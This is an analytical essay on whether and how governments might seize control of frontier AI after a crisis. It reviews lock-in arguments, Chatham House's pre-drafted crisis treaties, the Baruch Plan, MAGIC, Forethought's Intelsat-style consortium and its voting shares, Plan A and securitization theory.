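In his R Street Institute commentary, Adam Thierer finds calls for political control in every technological revolution. The commentary is mainly about whether governments should control AI. There have already been two rounds of such calls for AI, the first after ChatGPT and the second after Anthropic judged Mythos too powerful for immediate public release. Thierer opposes them all, whether from progressives, populists, national security hawks or the AI companies.

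Thierer argues that markets discover things no planner could know in advance. Many firms try different products, most of them fail, and the failures show which ideas work. In his view, a government that part-owned AI would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and competition and free speech would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. He rejects both "soft" and "hard" nationalization, but by "soft" he means government shareholdings and profit-sharing partnerships, not the control without ownership that Leicht expects.

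Even if Thierer is right about every harm, Leicht could still be right that governments will take control and keep it, because governments often keep policies that economists think foolish. Bad control would be short-lived only if its harms fell on people who noticed them and had the power to end it. The main harm that Thierer describes is hard to notice, because people don't miss a product that no company was allowed to invent. A loss of national competitiveness would be easier to see, especially if Chinese models overtook American ones, and might lead officials to relax control.

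Thierer's historical argument counts somewhat against the view that control would be brief. Thierer cites the history of government ownership and centralised control of communications technologies as proof of the damage they do, but governments must have taken control and kept it for some time to do that damage. Wakefield, who also thinks that fear of AI invites control in the name of safety, draws on a more hopeful precedent. Eastern American elites failed to hold back settlement of the West because settlers kept moving onto land that the government could barely police. Whether anyone could evade control of frontier AI in the same way depends on who can get the chips.

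## The view that a crisis could produce shared rules

Both Leicht and Leicht's critics mostly ask what one government would do after a crisis and how long it would keep its new powers, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a crisis could lead rival governments to accept common rules. They doubt that governments will agree on binding rules for AI until the consequences of having none become too serious to ignore, so they want governments to decide beforehand what to do when that happens. They don't want a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best". Common rules might make lock-in less likely, because governments would be watching what the others did with their models and chips.

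### The deadlock between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China each have a reason to refuse a treaty. The US government can already regulate its own AI companies, so it has no incentive to restrain them through an international agreement. China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its confidential weights and training processes, and an agreement without inspections would be hard to enforce.

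Nobody else is strong enough to push them. Countries such as Britain want access to the best models and to American investment. The UN works by consensus, which tends to weaken whatever it agrees on. Regulators have little money compared with the companies they regulate. The European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, partly because the companies hold most of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits will not solve the problem.

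Proponents of this view think a crisis could produce shared rules because it weakens vetoes, meaning any point where someone can block a decision. For instance, a president can refuse to sign, or an industry can lobby to defeat a bill. After a disaster, leaders have to decide quickly, and refusing to act may be worse for them than agreeing. But the opportunity soon passes as public attention moves on and established interests regroup.

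Washington and Beijing have moved a little closer to shared rules since the paper came out in March 2026. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how this will work.

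None of this required a disaster, though the September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent figures in technology and politics, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Alarm alone may therefore be enough to produce modest measures, and Wilkinson and colleagues had already allowed for limited cooperation in narrow areas. Binding rules are still out of reach. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific countries, Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

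### Chernobyl, banks, ransomware and COVID-19

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments on both sides of the Cold War accepted binding conventions on nuclear safety that their rivalry had previously blocked. According to Chatham House, they succeeded partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate, and partly because nobody could ignore a threat to human life that crossed borders. The precedent is encouraging because that rivalry was at least as bitter as today's. But the conventions dealt with accidents and did not limit nuclear arsenals. A similar agreement on AI might oblige governments to report failures without limiting what they do with their best models.

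The response to the financial crisis of 2007–08 is the clearest success among the paper's three detailed case studies. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so every government had a reason to cooperate. Experts understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and used emergency powers to bypass the usual obstacles. Governments then made the G20 their main forum for economic questions, created the Financial Stability Board to oversee the financial system, and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital.

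The rescue also concentrated authority. Its critics say it entrenched technocrats and financial regulators as guardians of the system. Rich countries dominated the bodies that wrote the new rules, and poorer countries had to accept the results. The G20 and the Financial Stability Board are still central almost 20 years later. Chatham House treats this durability as a success, but it is also what Leicht's ratchet effect would predict. The comparison is limited, because a board that coordinates regulators has much less power than an agency that runs frontier models would have.

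WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment to release them. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it from spreading by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises, but very little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with clarifying that states should not target hospitals and other critical infrastructure, but a footnote in their paper dates the relevant UN norms to as early as 2015, two years before the attack. WannaCry is therefore better evidence that a crisis can centralise authority within a country than that it can produce rules between countries.

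COVID-19 is the paper's main example of failed cooperation. Estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million, so the pandemic was severe enough to justify cooperation. But the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments competed for vaccines, and disputes about the origin of the virus turned into disputes about blame. Even the Pandemic Agreement that governments later adopted has no binding guidance on sharing vaccines fairly.

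Chatham House concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is undeniable and it harms all the major powers about equally. It also helps if people trust the experts in the field and institutions for coordination already exist. Three cases chosen for their variety can't show how often crises produce rules, but the conditions are plausible, and some AI crises would meet them much better than others. For example, if AI systems caused cascading failures in the world's financial markets, every major power would suffer, and central banks already have ways to coordinate a response.

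An AI-enabled attack would probably fail most of these tests. It would have a perpetrator, it might hit one country much harder than the rest, and investigators could take months to trace it. If someone used a Chinese open model to shut down American hospitals, the US government would have an obvious country to blame. An attack of this kind is also among the crises most likely to make a government take control of frontier AI at home, so it could easily produce consolidation without shared rules.

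### What governments would prepare

Crises more often activate existing arrangements than create new ones, so Chatham House recommends that diplomats draft treaties in advance. The drafts would settle the main obligations and how to enforce them, with modules that governments could match to the crisis. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. An American-led draft had existed for years before governments were ready to adopt it. Kigali shows that a finished draft speeds up an agreement once governments want one, but not whether a crisis would make them want one.

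The treaties would include red lines, kinds or levels of AI risk that governments agree in advance not to accept. Crossing one would trigger a set procedure, such as a duty to report AI-assisted work on biological weapons. Governments would also give their AI safety institutes, which now mostly test models and do research, a formal role in responding to crises. The institutes would need more money, and staff close to the politicians who make decisions.

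Developers would build circuit breakers and shutdown mechanisms into their systems. A circuit breaker, in the paper's sense, interrupts a model when it is about to produce something very dangerous, such as the solution to a problem holding up a chemical attack. A shutdown mechanism stops or pauses the whole system. Officials would set up back-channels like the hotline between Moscow and Washington, and companies would open emergency lines to governments, because governments could not otherwise see most of what was going wrong.

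Most of these preparations would be easier among allies. Chatham House suggests that teams of experts who respond to AI emergencies should begin with allied countries, such as those in the EU, the G7 or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. A formal international organisation might become feasible later, and some people want a single international body to develop frontier AI. Starting with allies is realistic, but it would not break the deadlock that the paper's proposals are meant to break, because China would have little reason to trust an emergency team built on an American intelligence partnership. Chatham House also describes binding global action to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis as "decades away at best", which is less hopeful than the paper's main argument suggests.

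### Sputnik and the race that followed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It was a warning shot, because it harmed nobody but led Americans to think that the Soviet Union might soon be able to put nuclear warheads overhead. Most of the underlying facts were already public, including a Soviet test of an intercontinental missile that August, but the satellite made people take them seriously. Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into American education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was three times what it had been before Sputnik.

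The shock of Sputnik in 1957 overcame resistance to spending, much as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect, but it led to a race. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, Moscow and Washington set up their hotline, probably in part because both had just faced the same danger, whereas in 1957 only Washington feared that it was falling behind. This fits the paper's condition that a crisis should harm the major powers about equally.

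American officials already talk about AI in a way that would favour a race. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the November agreement on military AI, he said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. AsiaOne also reported that the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips the same week. After a serious attack, officials who think this way would probably want American developers to go faster, and might take closer control of them to make sure they did.

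Chatham House hopes governments can prevent this by preparing to present a crisis as a threat to everyone. They would investigate its causes together, announce their findings jointly and practise in simulated emergencies. The paper's example is a joint British and EU statement that attributed a cyber threat to Russia. That statement united allies against a rival, and a similar one after an AI attack could make it harder to reach agreement with the rival. Joint investigation would help most if Chinese and American experts both took part, but China would have to relax the secrecy that now hinders a treaty.

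### Whether a plan limits emergency power

Wilkinson and colleagues concede that past crises "have not reliably produced good governance", only governance of some kind, and decline to say what good AI governance would look like. This leaves open the possibility that a government would use their preparations to take control and keep it. A crisis also weakens domestic vetoes, such as those of courts and legislatures. A safety institute with emergency powers and a tested shutdown mechanism would be very useful to an official who wanted lasting control of the industry.

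Chatham House proposes writing limits into the plan. Emergency powers would take effect automatically, but only under conditions the government had defined beforehand. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and contact other governments. Courts would set boundaries, and strict transparency rules would let outsiders see how officials used the powers. Chatham House says the aim is not to create a "regime of exception" that escapes democratic accountability.

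Predefined conditions restrain a government only if outsiders can tell whether events have met them. After the financial crisis, regulators began to score the world's most important banks, and banks that score above a threshold automatically get closer supervision. Nobody has a comparable score for loss of control over an AI system. Officials would have to judge whether it had happened, perhaps from classified evidence, and they would gain power if they decided that it had.

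The proposal also covers how emergency powers begin in much more detail than how they end. It describes the restrictions as temporary but sets no expiry date and no test for lifting them. This omission is serious because the argument for lock-in depends on how long emergency control lasts. A legislature could fix it by making the powers lapse unless it voted to renew them, though a frightened legislature might keep renewing them.

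Even a government without a plan could still act, as the June order against Anthropic showed, and Leicht expects such a government to overreact at first. A plan that puts conditions on powers the government already has would therefore probably restrain it. New powers are riskier, especially if they take effect before the limits on them do. The paper urges developers to consider shutdown mechanisms urgently, but the legal limits on using them would not exist until governments wrote them.

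## Proposals for a single international body to run frontier AI

The preparations that Chatham House recommends would leave frontier AI with the companies and countries that have it now. Some writers would instead give it to a single multinational body, because they think consolidation would end the race to build ever more capable models. The danger is that this body, or a government that controlled it, would have no rivals left to restrain it.

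### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a similar monopoly for nuclear energy in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, suggested an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which permanent members of the Security Council could not veto to protect themselves. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

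The plan failed mainly because the two sides could not agree on who should make concessions first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans still had their weapons. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the vote meant little without Soviet consent. A fairer offer might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years later.

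Hiroshima had met one of Chatham House's conditions for lasting rules by making the danger of nuclear weapons undeniable. But the danger did not threaten the United States and the Soviet Union equally, because only the United States had the bomb. Although American companies have a much smaller lead in AI, a plan that asked China to stop first would meet the same objection.

### One legal developer

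In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. MAGIC would be the only body legally allowed to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10^24 operations, which would fall as researchers found ways to build capable models with less computation. They preferred a monopoly to inspections of finished models because a model might become dangerous during training.

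MAGIC would keep its models in one isolated, heavily guarded facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Its scientists would accept background checks and secrecy agreements, and face prison for breaking those agreements. Members would require cloud companies to block large training runs and would deny AI chips, designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Any country could join and share in the benefits, such as medical discoveries, but many members would never see the most advanced research.

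Hausenloy and colleagues say little about who would govern MAGIC, give no voting rule, and name no crisis that would lead to its creation. They imagine the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home, with these bans growing into a treaty. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises democratic oversight and would let development proceed once world leaders and AI experts had judged it safe. But many world leaders do not answer to voters. Without a voting rule, it is impossible to tell whether MAGIC would restrain an American president or be controlled by one.

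Miotti returned to the subject with other co-authors in *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan from 2024. The first phase would stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, for 20 years. An international laboratory called GUARD would later take on the most advanced research. *A Narrow Path* calls on policymakers to act now rather than wait for a crisis. In an emergency, officials could call on a developer or its compute provider to shut a model down. One reader objected that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested letting a regulator shut models down directly. A regulator would probably act faster, but could also use this power for other purposes.

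### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed proposal comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI would have mostly commercial uses. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note marked as work in progress, turns the idea into a draft treaty.

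The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. China could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need its approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. That limit is a thousand times higher than the one Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. MAGIC would slow development, whereas Forethought wants training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project has enough of a lead to pause when necessary.

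Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to mechanisms for shutting them down. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude countries that did not agree from all AI-related trade.

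Forethought expects the project to begin with advocacy in Washington and a coalition of other democracies that bargains with the US government. It also wants a design ready in case some event suddenly changes political opinion. A crisis could therefore lead to the treaty, but would not bring it into effect automatically.

### When 52% of the votes is enough

Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies could not vote.

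If governments held and voted all the equity, the United States would have 52% of the votes. It could decide every ordinary question by itself, since these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or setting limits on the values it learns, need two-thirds. The United States would be 14.7 percentage points short, but could reach two-thirds with the votes of all the other founders. Everyone else together would have 48%, enough to block a major decision but not to pass anything without American support.

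Now suppose that companies bought the whole 23%. The American share of the votes would be

52 ÷ (100 − 23) ≈ 67.5%

If the 23% were sold to companies without votes, the United States would hold just over two-thirds of the remaining votes and could win every vote alone. American control would grow without any government giving up a vote. The same would happen before the 23% was sold, if unsold equity carried no votes. American control would then be greatest at the start, when the project chose its developer and set the first limits on its models.

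Forethought's summary includes a second safeguard: at least two-thirds of the founding members must also approve any major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five others, and any four of the others could block a decision. But the draft treaty omits this safeguard and counts amendments as major decisions, so a United States with 67.5% of the votes could rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight, and the draft includes a warning that its details are almost certainly wrong, but once the treaty was in force, correcting it would require American consent.

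Physical control of the data centres might matter more than votes. Splitting the encrypted weights protects stored copies, but ordinary computers have to decrypt a model to run it. If American officials took over a data centre where the model was already running, the other founders would have to rely on their shutdown mechanisms.

The history of Intelsat is mildly encouraging. The United States began with about 61% of the votes under interim agreements, but the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped every member at 40%. Forethought's treaty is also interim, with permanent terms due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. But in the 1970s the United States still needed other countries to use and pay for the satellites, and by the time the treaty's permanent terms are due, it might no longer need its partners' money or scientists.

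### Plan A and other calls for limits

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, proposed Plan A. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Although the plan includes a body called the Consortium, it would not create a monopoly, because existing companies would keep training and selling models.

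In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, describes how it would work. After several shocks like the one Anthropic's Mythos caused, an American president concludes that nobody can control the race and proposes joint regulation to China. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of existing ones, and move these chips to data centres that each side can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba may then train models up to a ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. Other countries join with little say. In the mid-2030s, development pauses when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and those systems spend years working on how to make superintelligence safe.

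Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The two governments would therefore have limited time, and better chips and algorithms would make hidden projects easier. The plan also avoids Baruch's mistake, because both countries would open their data centres. China, which is behind, would gain enforced parity, and the United States would give up its lead.

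Plan A therefore proposes limits on developers, but two governments would have the power to set them. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked who would set the ceiling, and what would stop them from keeping it low to profit from the scarcity. The plan's final step, which goes further than anything in MAGIC, is to give AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. This would happen around 2040, once the governments are very confident that their systems are trustworthy. Elected and unelected leaders would still make ordinary policy, but the systems would refuse to help with a coup. This would prevent a dictator from locking in control by force, but it would itself be a lock-in if people could not take the power back without the systems' consent.

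Employees of AI developers made a more modest request the same month in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The letter warns that AI may soon automate AI research, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask for an immediate pause, and it leaves open who would decide on one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, put the number of signatories above 1,200. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who also signed, describes a collective action problem in *Import AI 467* and wants companies and governments to coordinate on how fast development should go.

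In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to slow down, and other major developers backed the call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Policymakers were divided. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggested that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. These incentives are also an argument for a monopoly, since a body without competitors could slow down whenever it wanted.

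Britain is asking for less still, with no single developer and no ceiling on capabilities. On 30 November 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 in 2027. Developers would tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they managed those risks. People would have to be able to notice when AI was going wrong and step in. Governments would also try to keep AI away from bad actors. The compact's main principle is that humans must always control AI, but it does not specify which humans.

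### A safer coalition or a single point of capture

The main arguments for a single body are that a monopoly would end the race, so developers could stop to investigate a dangerous model without fear of being overtaken, and that a body run by several countries would be safer than one belonging to a single state. Forethought argues that each member of a coalition would fear domination by the others and so insist on checks. It adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group of democracies is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

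The second argument depends on the median leader making the decisions. In Forethought's plan, the United States would settle ordinary questions alone, so an American president with authoritarian ambitions could do a great deal before a major decision came to a vote. The first argument is stronger because allies that control the supply of chip-making equipment can demand real checks before they join, though they would have to do so while the United States still needed them.

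Critics worry that a monopoly creates a single point of capture, because someone who took over the only legal developer would face no competing developers. Forethought partly agrees, listing the concentration and abuse of power among the disadvantages of an international project compared with regulated private companies. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* adds that other countries might restrain one leading country by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain. They would find it somewhat harder to restrain a consortium that contained the whole supply chain and had more military power. A larger membership would make the body more legitimate but leave fewer outsiders who could stop it if its internal checks failed.

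Excluded countries might not wait to see whether those checks worked. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival, so those rivals would sabotage its projects. They might begin with cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it could deter bids for a monopoly. It mainly considers a bid by one state, but the Chinese government would probably see little difference between an American project and a consortium in which Washington had 52% of the votes. Forethought's proposed rewards for countries in good standing are meant to reduce this danger. They might satisfy a small country, but a nuclear power has more to lose and could do more damage.

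Deterrence by sabotage would also be less stable than nuclear deterrence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, observes that the United States and Russia can each detect a missile launch and know that the other can too. With AI, governments would have to rely on experts who disagree about whether a project had become dangerous, so they might attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone. The essay asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and objects that Plan A has no adequate procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's data centres.

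Admitting China as a full member would remove the most likely saboteur, but it would also give an authoritarian government a share of control and leave almost nobody strong enough to oppose the body from outside. Plan A handles this better than MAGIC because two rival governments and several companies would keep their own staff and models. Either government could leave if the agreement became abusive, which protects against lock-in. The ability to leave is also the plan's main weakness as a way to control AI, because a departure would restart the race.

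None of these bodies could take charge in the first weeks of a crisis. Even the American offer of 1946 came ten months after Hiroshima, and negotiations had barely begun by then. A government can issue an order to its own companies in a day, as the United States did in June 2026. An international body would therefore most likely have to persuade a government to hand over emergency powers already in use.

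## How AI comes to be treated as a security emergency

Before a government uses emergency powers over AI, officials usually have to convince others that the danger justifies those powers. Scholars of international relations call this securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Whether an AI incident leads to a government takeover of AI depends partly on who makes this case and who has to believe it.

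### Speakers, audiences and exceptional measures

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word is itself an action, like making a promise. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it. Wæver warned that people in power can always try to use this claim to gain control over an issue.

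Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its survival. The referent object is often the state, but it may also be an industry, a national identity or the climate. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take measures that the normal rules would not allow. This process does not depend on how large the danger really is. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have used terrorism, not traffic accidents, to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

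In the 1998 version of securitization theory, declaring something a security problem is only a securitizing move, which becomes a successful securitization once the relevant audience accepts it. A president's speech declaring AI a security problem could therefore fail. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, and by that definition the speech alone could have been enough to securitize AI.

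The 1998 book says little about who the audience is or how anyone could tell that it had agreed. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement lets officials act. They also distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over the British public on invading Iraq, but winning the vote in Parliament was enough for him to go ahead.

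Governments also regulate dangerous products without declaring an emergency. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of models above a certain size report how they trained and tested them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, consider this normal politics, because drug companies and aircraft makers face similar requirements. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. A rule can therefore serve national security without being exceptional. It becomes exceptional when officials escape limits that ordinarily bind them, such as the need for a vote or a published reason. Some scholars reject this distinction altogether, and it is unclear in places. Export controls, for example, are a routine part of trade law but can shut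 a company out of a foreign market.

### Who has accepted the case about AI

Scientists and developers made some of the best-known early claims. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count it as an attempt to securitize AI on behalf of all humanity. But the statement contained no specific proposal, and it is hard to name a rule that any government set aside because of it. A year later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a much more specific request. It recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence.

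Anthropic was among those describing the danger, since it had at first held back its own Mythos model. In 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and the June order restricted its models although no law required permission for a release. Both actions come closer to the theory's idea of exceptional politics than anything in Biden's order.

Few people outside the executive branch had to accept the June order or the blacklist. Neither needed a new vote in Congress, because officials relied on powers they already claimed to have. Public scepticism may therefore not prevent emergency control, which may need acceptance only from a few officials and a company that decides to comply. But measures with so little support also have few defenders. The government has since lifted the June order, and a judge has voided the blacklist.

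Alarming events do not guarantee successful securitization either. The safety failures of summer 2026 led only to a voluntary accord in September. By then, American officials had only partly securitized AI. They had taken exceptional measures against one company's products for limited periods, but had not persuaded Congress or the courts to accept lasting measures.

Foreign audiences also matter if a government wants its restrictions to work abroad. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms that have had good experiences with Chinese technology may not believe the claim.

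### What official documents contain

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts, including government reports, statements by scientists, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which codes appeared together. They looked for two ways of presenting AI as a security issue. In a threat-based text, an enemy endangers the country and the government must act urgently, perhaps in secret. A risk-based text describes harms that might arise from many causes, and recommends precautions and continuing supervision.

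The US government produced both threat-based and risk-based documents. "Regulation" accounted for 20.32% of the codes in Biden's executive order and "militarization" for 1.60%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the proportions were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions, since a commission on national security will tend to look for adversaries. They had too few documents to separate this explanation from a difference between administrations, because most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. If they are right about institutions, which agency takes charge in the first days of a crisis matters a great deal, because an intelligence agency would be more likely than a commerce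 department to describe an accident as an attack.

The study counts words, which can show how speakers try to persuade people but not whether anyone believed them. It therefore measures securitizing moves rather than successful securitizations. Its texts end in 2024.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China from 2023 to 2025. They built a network of words for each, linking words that appeared within 15 words of each other. To find the closest companions of "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance:

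NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of 15-word windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they appear only together.

In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health", with a score of 0.517. In the American texts it was closest to "robustness", at 0.383. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.242. The most influential terms in each network, those linked to other well-connected terms, included "conformity assessment" in Europe, "education" and "employment" in the United States, and the labelling of AI-generated content in China. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. Europe regulates a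 product that needs a certificate, the United States a system that must work reliably, and China a service that must not disturb social order. They call this structural incommensurability, and expect it to defeat attempts at coordination even when governments want to cooperate.

The European result is well supported, because "health" appears in 975 windows and "safety" is in 715 of them. The American result is fragile. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, which a single use of the word would produce if the window moved one word at a time, so the conclusion about how the US government understands safety may rest on one sentence. The American texts also include Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked, and predate the measures of 2026.

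Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have already securitized AI. But their evidence, which includes certificates, sector regulators and registration, fits better with the view that governments talked about AI as a danger and then mostly handled it through ordinary administration. It also suggests a difficulty for Chatham House's plan to draft treaties before a crisis, since a red line on "AI safety" could be read as covering defective products in Brussels and threats to public order in Beijing.

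### A threat to the nation or to humanity

Leaders can present the same danger as a threat to their own country or to everyone. The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why governments so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity as a whole. According to its abstract, which *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, nobody has the authority to speak for humanity, so such action depends on whether the great powers agree. They can agree when leaders fear the danger more than they fear one another, but otherwise they compete for power, even if this makes the shared danger worse.

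Sears examined the attempt to put atomic energy under international control from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He attributed the outcomes to how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat. Three cases are too few to separate these causes, and the AI case was unfinished when he wrote. Still, the theory fits the Baruch Plan, which failed although the United States and the Soviet Union both knew what an atomic bomb could do.

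Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts a government AI project, presents AI mainly as a national matter. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the essay names the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the main danger. Sears's theory suggests that telling American officials their country's survival depends on beating China helps create the race, because officials who believe it will regard a pause or a joint project as surrender. Aschenbrenner could answer that the Chinese government will compete whatever Americans write. That may be true, but officials have overestimated a rival before, and a government convinced that it is in a race has little reason to check its estimate of the other side.

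Measures that a government takes out of fear for its own security can also protect other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments gave up biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security before they negotiated the convention. If Washington made developers guard their models' weights against Chinese spies, terrorists would find the weights harder to steal too. The choice of measure may therefore matter more than whom a government says it is protecting, because secure storage helps almost everyone, while a crash programme to overtake a rival probably doesn't.

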